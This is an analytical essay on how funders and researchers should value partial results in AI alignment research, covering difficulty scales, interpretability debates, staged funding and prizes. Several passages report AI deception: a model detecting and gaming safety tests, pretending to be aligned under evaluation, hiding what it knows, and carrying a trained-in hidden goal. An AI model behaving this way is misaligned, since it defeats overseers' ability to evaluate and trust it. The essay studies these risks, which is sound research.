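Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, claims that alignment outcomes are bimodal, with most close to either total success or existential catastrophe and few in between. Worley concludes that, other things being equal, it is better to ignore a research programme that would have worked than to pursue one that unexpectedly fails.

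That conclusion also depends on assuming that an unexpected failure does more damage than a missed success. This is plausible for a method that a company relies on when it deploys a dangerous system, but much less so for a theoretical project that runs out of ideas, where the main loss is time and money.

Even if only two outcomes are possible, a research result can have any value in between, because it can change the probability of the better outcome by any amount. Suppose achieving the full goal in the invented example, valued at 1,000 units, would raise humanity's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. A partial guarantee that raises it by 0.4 points is then worth 40 units. Critics who think the partial guarantee is worth nothing have to argue that it would leave the probability unchanged.

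### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Cotton-Barratt's 2014 work on the value of research starts from a pure threshold model, in which a problem of difficulty *D* is completely solved once researchers have spent *D* units of effort, and not solved at all before that. Nobody knows *D* in advance, and for a problem like alignment people may not even know its order of magnitude. As a rough test for this kind of ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should seem more than 30% likely to contain *D*.

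He then uses a log-uniform distribution, in which *D* is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y*. Its density is 1/(*D* ln(*y*/*x*)). Adding this up from *x* to *z* gives the chance that researchers have solved the problem by the time they have spent *z*:

P(solved by *z*) = ∫ₓᶻ d*D* / (*D* ln(*y*/*x*)) = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

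Suppose the difficulty is somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years.

| Total effort in researcher-years (invented) | Chance of a solution | Chance added by one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.0 points |
| 100 | 25% | 0.11 points |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.011 points |
| 10,000 | 75% | 0.0011 points |

Each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 points. The actual payoff still jumps, but the expected payoff rises gradually because the jump could come at almost any level of effort. In expectation, each extra year adds less than the one before.

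Researchers should update these figures as they go. If a solution exists but 1,000 researcher-years have passed without finding it, *D* must be in the upper half of the range, so the next tenfold increase in researcher-years has a 50% chance of success. If people initially saw only a 50% chance that a solution exists, the failure so far lowers that to one in three, and the chance of success in the next tenfold increase to about 17%.

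This reply to the threshold argument is about effort, and it doesn't show that a result short of the goal has any value. If *D* is 10,000 and everyone stops at 9,000, the world is no safer than at the start. The intermediate tiers of an outcome ladder rest on a different claim, that some results are useful even if nobody ever finishes the job. Cotton-Barratt's model leaves such results out, and when a reader asked, he agreed that binary success is not always a good model.

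Under a pure threshold, a component can still be valuable if other people continue the work. Suppose a tool makes all research on the problem 10% more productive, which has the same effect as 10% more effort. As long as total effort ends up within the range, the tool adds

log 1.1 / log 10,000 = 1.0 percentage point

to the chance of a solution. If a solution is worth 1,000 units, the tool is worth about 10, compared with the 1 unit that the invented ladder gives a component. It is worth nothing if everyone else gives up. It could also be worth very little if it helps with the wrong part of the problem, since one sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty, as Cotton-Barratt notes.

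### Bad ideas and hard problems

A failed attempt can be informative even when the payoff is all or nothing, but the information is ambiguous. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) models a researcher who receives 1 unit for solving a problem and nothing otherwise. The researcher can spend resources to think up a new approach, which may be flawed and never work. A valid approach eventually works, and tends to work sooner if the problem is easy. After a long time without success, the researcher can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

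In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem has a 50% chance of being hard, and valid approaches work at twice the rate on an easy problem as on a hard one. The best strategy is to try one approach for 1.06 units of time, then a second for the same amount of time. The researcher then returns to the first and works on both for a short while before thinking up a third. Wu's formulas give the following beliefs along the way.

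| Stage | Chance that the first approach is valid | Chance that the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 50% |
| After the first approach fails | 41% | 60% |
| After the second also fails | 43% | 69% |

The second failure makes the first approach slightly more likely to be valid, because it suggests that the problem is hard and that the first approach may just have needed more time. If the researcher had known from the start how hard the problem was, returning to an abandoned approach would never have been worthwhile.

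ARC's trouble explaining a network with 432 parameters could likewise mean that its approach is flawed or that trained networks are harder to explain than anyone expected. If a rival group tried a different method on the same network and also failed, the second explanation would become more likely. That would be a reason to think better of ARC's approach, but not to be more optimistic that it will succeed, because in Wu's model the expected rate of success on the first approach always falls when the second one fails.

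In the model, the researcher stops thinking of new approaches after a certain number if a hard problem is impossible, but never stops if it is merely slow to solve.

### Easier and harder worlds

Alignment researchers disagree about how difficult alignment is. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has described a range of possibilities, from very easy to impossible. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands this range into a scale. Each level corresponds to the technique that would suffice to align AI powerful enough to transform society.

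| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the AI clearly bad goals |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, which adds judgments made by an AI |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they couldn't judge alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that aligned AI systems have helped to improve |
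| 6 | Oversight that also uses advanced interpretability tools to detect deception inside the model |
| 7 | Contained experiments on AI systems that could cause a catastrophe |
| 8 | Theory developed in advance, because experiments would be useless or too dangerous |
| 9 | A fundamentally different kind of AI from deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

Martin intends each technique to solve every problem that the earlier ones solve, and more. If the true difficulty is Level 6, Level 5 methods fail and Level 6 methods succeed. But nobody knows the true level, so each step up the scale raises the chance of success. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the difficulty is Level 3 or below, a 25% chance that it is Level 4 or 5, and a 15% chance that it is Level 6. Improving methods from Level 3 to Level 5 adds 25 percentage points to the chance that they are good enough,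 and reaching Level 6 adds another 15.

Partial solutions could be valuable even if no one finishes the most ambitious version, because the problem may turn out to be easier than its most pessimistic researchers expect. However, AI can require higher-level methods as it improves. Martin wrote that GPT-4 probably needed Level 2 or 3 methods and that its successor might need Level 5. A method that works on one generation of models could fail on the next, although the first generation might help researchers find a better method in time.

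Some researchers have recently become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple, who wrote ARIA's first Safeguarded AI thesis, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. A perfect solution could then lower the risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points, so by this measure it would be worth between a tenth and a fifth of what it was before. Another researcher left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. Transformer disagrees and considers some of the biggest problems far from solved.

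### Degrees of solving the problem

People also mean different things by a solution. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes them by two goals. The first is to avoid losing control to AI systems that seek power against their developers' intentions. The second is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, AI vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task. Carlsmith calls it failure to miss the first goal, "costly non-failure" to achieve only the first, and victory to achieve both.

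He also describes three ways not to fail. People can avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents, handle it by building them but using them only for a limited set of tasks, such as mathematics, or solve it by learning to use their main beneficial abilities safely. Avoiding or handling the problem can count as victory if other tools, such as less capable AI systems, provide most of the benefits.

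Carlsmith's definition of a solution leaves out several stricter standards. Developers might want methods that stay safe for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or that let careful developers keep up with reckless ones. They might want safety for the next few decades, or permanently. The most demanding standard is complete alignment, in which an AI fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection.

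An evaluator has to decide whether the full goal means complete alignment or safe access to the main benefits, because complete alignment is much less likely. Even a solution in Carlsmith's sense could be worth little. The developer that finds it might do so after another developer's AI has escaped, or might be too weak to affect what reckless competitors do. Failure also comes in degrees, because AI systems could take control of only part of civilisation.

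In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He accepts that if a superintelligence optimises extremely hard for long-term goals that are slightly wrong, the future may end up with almost no value. But he thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Such an AI needs to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually encounters, which doesn't require a correct view of everything people value. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would but are reliable enough for many uses.

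This is a good reason to think the threshold is lower than complete alignment, but it doesn't remove the threshold. Carlsmith concedes that an AI might find a harmful plan that its rules don't forbid, or pretend to be aligned while developers test it. Its good behaviour would also have to carry over to dangerous situations on the first attempt, which is Yudkowsky's central worry. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI systems with strange motivations, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

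### Is a good future all or nothing?

Even if humanity keeps control of AI, the future could be better or worse. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule largely leaves out these differences. Under the rule, people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, which is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

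Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that possible futures probably don't divide into the near-worthless and the near-best. In its main example, governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would be more authoritarian, and the future would be 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. Under Maxipok, the principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, governments should form it, even though doing so lowers expected value. If a future in which humanity survives without the world government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without that government and 0.95 with it.

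Forethought's general formula separates the two effects. If *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* is the average value of a future without one, then an action that changes *P*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₀ to *K*₁ is worth

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

For the world government, this is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04.

Forethought considers three reasons why surviving futures might be almost equally good, or else almost worthless. Any decent civilisation might eventually discover what is right and do it. Value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. Or the best uses of resources might be so much better than all others that a future without them is close to worthless by comparison.

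The paper replies that a permanent dictator could know what is right and not care. It adds that a limit on how good the future can be does not limit how bad it can be, and that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. The last reply is the most convincing because it holds even if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than other uses. If people who pursue the best uses control 30% of all resources and everyone else does no harm, the future gets about 30% of its possible value.

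These differences matter in the long run only if they last. Forethought thinks advanced AI could enforce a set of laws or values indefinitely, and considers a permanent arrangement of this kind at least as likely this century as human extinction. These events have no precedent, so an evaluator could reasonably give that judgment much less weight.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and futures without one achieve half of their possible value on average. Research that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the possible value. Research that raises the average from 50% to 51% adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.8%. Work on whose values a powerful AI should follow might raise the average. A verified SSH server probably wouldn't, and its value to the long-term future would come almost entirely from reducing risk. That kind of partial success still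 counts under maxipok, since even a tiny increase in the probability of an OK outcome has value.

### Results that do harm

The invented ladder starts at zero, as if the worst a project could do were to waste its funding. Some results are worse than nothing. Martin argues that a technique too weak for the true level of difficulty can make AI look aligned while hiding the ways in which it isn't. It may also make AI more capable and more profitable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback has done. The same technique could therefore be very useful if alignment is easy and harmful if it is hard. If it is good enough with probability *q*, brings a benefit *G* when it is and does harm *H* when it isn't, then

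value = *qG* − (1 − *q*)*H*

With illustrative values of 50 units for the benefit and 10 for the harm, the technique is worth 8 units if *q* is 30% and −4 if *q* is 10%. It breaks even when *q* is about 17%.

More rigorous research can create false confidence too. The earlier proof that limits the risk of harm to 1 in 10,000 could still leave a risk of about 5%, because its world model may be wrong. A company that overlooked this might deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, so the proof could make the world more dangerous even though it contains no errors.

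Suppose the invented ladder of outcomes also includes a 5% chance that the project produces a misleading result worth −100 units, and the chance of "nothing usable" falls by 5 percentage points.

| Invented example | Full goal at 1% | Full goal at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder starting at zero | 12.82 | 3.82 |
| Ladder with a misleading result | 7.82 | −1.18 |

If the full goal has a 1% chance of being achieved, the possible harm reduces the agenda's value by 39%. If the chance is 0.1%, the possible harm makes the agenda worse than doing nothing. A funder who supports an agenda mainly for its intermediate results therefore has the most reason to ask how much harm a misleading result would do.

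Martin thinks that uncertainty about how difficult alignment is weakens the claim that this kind of research does more harm than good. Olah advises supporting any method that goes beyond what researchers would otherwise work on and would reduce the risk in some scenarios. But this condition counts the benefits in easier worlds and leaves out the harm in harder ones, so a method could meet it and still have a negative expected value. A range such as "0.2 to 5" in Squiggle also leaves out harm because it never goes below zero. The evaluator has to add harmful outcomes separately.

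## Does a graded model change what gets funded or stopped?

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two equally expensive agendas. Agenda A has a 1% chance of a full solution worth 1,000 units and otherwise produces nothing. Agenda B has a 0.5% chance of the same solution, and its intermediate results are worth 6 units in expectation.

| Invented choice | Agenda A | Agenda B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
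| Binary model | 10 | 5 | A |
| Graded model | 10 | 11 | B |
| Graded model, with B's intermediate value halved | 10 | 8 | A |

A is 0.5 percentage points more likely to produce the full solution, and that advantage is worth 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units. The funder should choose B only if B's intermediate results are worth more than that. If the full solution were worth 2,000 units instead of 1,000, B's intermediate results would have to be worth more than 10. If both agendas had the same intermediate value, the funder would choose A under either model.

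Two funders can agree about every probability and still choose differently because they disagree about what partial results are worth. Funders who choose differently need to know whether they disagree about the probabilities or about the value of partial results, since different evidence would settle each question.

### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has a real dispute of this kind. Its most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a network completely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, once hoped for this, but Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda now considers that vision probably dead. Later that year, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety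 of advanced AI and judges its methods by "proxy tasks", measurable tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

Nanda's team takes its main example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaving well in them. Researchers then found a direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with noticing a test, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about what the model was doing. The direction might also have contained something that causes misbehaviour, which would make the 8% misleading, but the team doubts this.

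Leo Gao defended the ambitious goal at about the same time in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by making it print messages, where each message gives a little information and the overall picture can be confusing or wrong. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Such understanding should also remain useful for longer, since someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of when it will stop working.

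Gao points to real progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen of its attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the group trains its models to be easier to understand.

| Disagreement | Nanda's team | Gao | What it affects in a graded model |
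|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone fully understand a frontier model? | It is far out of reach, though not ruled out | It might be impossible, but researchers have made a lot of progress | Probability of the full goal |
| How useful is partial understanding? | It already helps with safety | It gives quicker benefits, but may stop working without warning | Value of the intermediate tiers |
| Do results on tiny models lead anywhere? | They may reflect quirks that don't generalise | Understanding one model teaches researchers how to understand a larger one | Chance of moving up a tier |

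The two sides are fairly close on the first row. Nanda's team calls ambitious work "one bet among several" and says it should continue. The team also accepts that basic science might have a heavier tail than its own approach, though its members disagree about how much weight to give this. The team's main claim is about where the next researcher should go. A commenter on Gao's essay thought full understanding was unattainable because no human could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, but still wanted most of the ambitious agendas in the portfolio.

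The second row matters more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitoring tool is worth 1 unit for each generation of AI models on which it works. If it works on one generation, it has a probability *r* of working on the next. Its expected value is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

which is 2 units if *r* is 50% and 10 units if *r* is 90%. Two people could agree completely about how well the tool works today and still value it five times differently. Gao's argument is largely that *r* is low for methods nobody understands. Nanda's team puts extra weight on the possibility that very advanced AI arrives within two to five years, in which case a tool has to last for only a few generations.

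Some of the argument is about how much research is worth if it falls short of solving misalignment. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that whole parts of AI safety no longer even aim to solve it. Another replied that many people believe piecemeal work can substantially reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world happens this way. The first commenter would give the intermediate tiers much less value than the second, and more research on neural networks would probably not settle their disagreement.

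Google DeepMind also published a companion post that sets a narrower goal for partial understanding. If a model introduces a security flaw into important code, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or confused. They can gather evidence about that one incident without proving that the model is safe in general. The team considers interpretability good at providing this kind of insight but weak at being complete or precise. Incomplete explanations also loosened the guarantees in the compact proofs for tiny networks.

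### Why the team gave up on its main method

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to one concept, which would make any model much easier to interpret.

The team mostly measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activity. It later considered this a mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can mislead. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of the four leading designs tested accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

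In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team tried a more practical test: detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind, some of which used unfamiliar tricks to get past a model's safeguards. They expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to work best on the unfamiliar cases.

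The opposite happened. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity directly, scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect. A detector using a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 fit them but did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

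The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have relied on question marks instead of signs of harm. Fixing this probably improved the linear probe too, though the researchers think they could have found the flaw in other ways.

The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues did not think one disappointing test alone justified this, and they became less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have done best on that test. But other groups had also found that autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on several tasks, and there were few clear successes.

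This example shows how a graded view can affect a decision to stop. A binary evaluator would have learned very little from the test, since everybody already knew that sparse autoencoders had not produced full understanding. The test was informative because it checked a lower tier. Smith and colleagues had reasoned that if the method would ever help with ambitious tasks, it should already make something new possible. It did not, which lowered both the expected value of the intermediate tiers and the probability of reaching the highest one.

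Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on concepts researchers already know but are especially good at discovering ones they don't. Nanda's team agrees that they are powerful for discovery and has kept them as a tool. The team had good reason to choose something between full funding and none, whereas a binary model would have supported one or the other, depending on the chance of complete success.

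### Good news about neurons

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders partly because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. He examined each neuron's positive and negative activity separately in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while only 2–4% remain mysterious. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

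In Cammarata's account, a neuron that seems to have several jobs has usually expanded from one idea to related ones. One neuron learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion paper, reports that neurons are predictable and that people can describe them concisely.

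*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, supports part of this. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related ideas.

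Sceptics mostly doubt that this will lead to an understanding of whole networks. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Each neuron might be easy to describe even as the combination gets harder to follow.

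Conditional probabilities show which estimate each piece of evidence changes. In an invented example, an evaluator starts with a 10% chance that researchers can understand a network's basic parts and, if they can, a 10% chance that they can then understand the whole network. The overall chance is 1%. If the research on neurons raises the first figure to 50%, the overall chance becomes 5%. If the sceptics then persuade the evaluator to cut the second figure to 2%, the overall chance returns to 1%. A funder who asked only for the overall chance would miss that both the research and the sceptics had changed the evaluator's mind.

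The same research also produced intermediate results that are useful even if nobody ever explains a whole network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that chosen neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, and help auditors find hidden behaviours.

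Ten days later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction much like that of Nanda's team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had aimed for full understanding but shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems, and researchers need to find out why.

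These reasons are about the value of partial results, which has risen because people need them sooner. They don't imply that full understanding has become less likely. In a graded model, the full goal can become more likely while the case for other work gets stronger. For example, A's chance of reaching the full goal could rise from 1% to 1.2%, making A worth 12 units, while the urgency of current problems raises B's intermediate value from 6 units to 9. B would then be worth 14 units and still be the better choice.

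Neither Nanda's team nor Gao put probabilities and values on these arguments. The dispute shows that thinking about partial success can change what researchers do, but it is not evidence that a formal calculation would have changed their choices further.

### Paying in stages

A funder can pay for one stage, check which tier the project has reached, and then decide whether to pay for the next.

The invented ladder has an expected value of 12.82 units. Suppose the first stage costs 4 units and has a 40% chance of producing at least a component, while the second stage costs 10 units and is the only way to reach the higher tiers. Under the ladder's assumptions, a project that fails to produce a component goes no further.

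| Invented example | Expected value | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to both stages at the start | 12.82 | 14 | −1.18 |
| Pay for the second stage only if there is a component | 12.82 | 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 8 | 4.82 |

The funder should reject the project if it has to commit to both stages, but accept the project if it can stop after the first. The right to stop is worth 6 units, because there is a 60% chance of saving the second stage's cost of 10 units.

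Most of this benefit doesn't depend on the intermediate tiers being valuable. If only the full goal is worth anything, the project's expected value is 10 units. Committing to both stages then loses 4 units, while paying in stages gains 2. Reaching a worthless tier can still be evidence that the project will go further, so even someone who believes alignment has a threshold payoff should want an outcome ladder.

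The checkpoint also has to be reasonably accurate. Once a project has produced a component, the second stage adds an expected 31.05 units for a cost of 10, a gain of 21.05. If the assessment wrongly stops a fifth of the projects that deserve to continue, the net value at the start falls from 4.82 to

−4 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.8 × 21.05) = 3.14

If it wrongly stops more than about 57% of them, the funder shouldn't start. This is a serious concern for theoretical research, which can go a long time without producing anything an outsider would recognise as progress.

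Nanda's team tries to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory direction is promising, and recommends no more than one extension without a proxy task to confirm the results. The team admits that some areas need longer, such as developing new types of network. Two weeks is probably enough to find out whether a linear probe works, but it would be a poor test of ARC's attempt to explain trained networks. If most of the most valuable successes come late, a strict deadline could remove most of the expected value while making the average project look more productive.

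ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, stays involved in projects after funding them. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how its programme directors manage risk by changing the milestones, budgets and timelines of projects already under way. The study shows that a public funder can work this way. But it describes one agency's practice and doesn't experimentally compare managed projects with similar ones left alone, so it can't establish how much the changes improved the results.

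A checkpoint also lets the funder respond to news from outside the project, as ARIA did when it cancelled its machine-learning strand because of progress elsewhere. For ambitious alignment research, responding to such news may be as valuable as stopping failing projects.

### A prize for partial answers

Funders can also pay for partial results after they appear. ARC tried this in early 2022 with a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still seems to be there, and the AI might know that it is gone. An AI trained on human judgments may learn to report what people watching the camera would believe instead of what it knows.

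ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed training methods. A proposal could win by getting around the counterexamples ARC had already published, even if ARC then thought of a new one that defeated it. ARC had thus defined a fairly clear level of success short of a full solution, for a theoretical problem that nobody knew how to solve.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It then published the main approaches along with counterexamples to them. Nobody had solved the problem, and ARC went on to develop the plan for mechanistic explanations that it is still pursuing. The contest clearly bought a broad search for ideas and a public record of why they failed. It is much harder to tell how much it contributed to ARC's later research.

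The size of the prizes also affects what people attempt. ARC's largest possible prize was ten times its smallest, while the full goal in the invented ladder is worth 1,000 times as much as a component. Suppose an entrant has a 30% chance of winning $5,000 with a modest idea, or a 1% chance of winning $50,000 with a much harder one. The expected winnings are $1,500 for the modest idea and $500 for the harder one, so the entrant has a financial reason to choose the modest idea even if the harder one would be far more valuable to the world. Few funders could afford prizes in proportion to the value of solving alignment, so graded prizes will tend to attract work on the lower tiers.

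### Aiming for easy tiers

Once partial success counts, researchers have a reason to make it easy to claim. In the choice between A and B, B's team could get its agenda chosen by persuading the funder that intermediate results worth 3 units are worth 6. That may be much easier than defending a higher chance of solving alignment, because people can picture a useful tool and will rarely check its value later. Even if everyone is honest, the funder will tend to pick the agenda whose partial results it has overestimated most, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

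A team can also change its work to suit the ladder. Suppose it could either produce a simple component with 90% probability, for an expected value of 0.9 units, or pursue the invented agenda, with an expected value of 12.82. A funder who counts the share of projects that reach any tier would see success rates of 90% and 40%, and would reward the first plan even though its expected value is about a fourteenth of the second's.

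Gao describes a similar problem within interpretability. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones. Someone who then adopts a stricter measure may do better research without getting results that look more impressive than earlier ones. Gao thinks the field should give more credit for rigour. Otherwise, the easiest way to publish is to stay at a level of rigour that others have already reached.

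Definitions can also drift without dishonesty. The same commenter who doubted that full understanding was possible considered several weaker versions of it, ending with explanations that are merely more robust than those of pragmatic methods, and asked why anyone would still call that ambitious. Cammarata's 90% raises a similar difficulty. A tier defined as "researchers understand 90% of a model's neurons" would be easy to reach if researchers defined "one job" loosely, and perhaps impossible if they defined it strictly.

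The most obvious remedy is to write down each tier before the work begins and keep the original wording. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how this can work. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026 and archived the original text.

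The archive lets an outsider compare the result with the promise. For instance, the goal mentions chemical and biological weapons, and the completion notice describes a comparison with bug bounties for the biological weapons safeguards, so a reader can ask what happened with the chemical ones. But Anthropic planned to assess the goal through its own report, so the arrangement does more to prevent unannounced changes to the wording than to prevent lenient grading.

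Psychology provides some evidence that advance commitments matter. Some journals review a study's plan and agree to publish it before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of these studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that funders should be suspicious of success rates when researchers can choose the test afterwards.

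Outside judges help guard against generous marking, but a stronger safeguard is a test whose answer the researchers don't know. In one exercise that Nanda's team recommends, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The second group couldn't win by redefining success. But Nanda's team points out that the investigators had access to data that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a clever search could find the goal without much understanding of the model. An independent judge would have been right to record a success, but on an easier task than the one the funder cared about.

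For this reason, Nanda's team advises researchers to replace a proxy task when it no longer tracks the real goal. For example, a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss strategic deception completely. Replacing a bad test conflicts with fixing every tier in advance, but a funder can handle this by asking an outside judge to approve the change and then scoring the project against both the old and new definitions. If a project fails the old test and passes the new one, the funder should find out which test better measures what it wanted to buy, and only then pay for the next stage.
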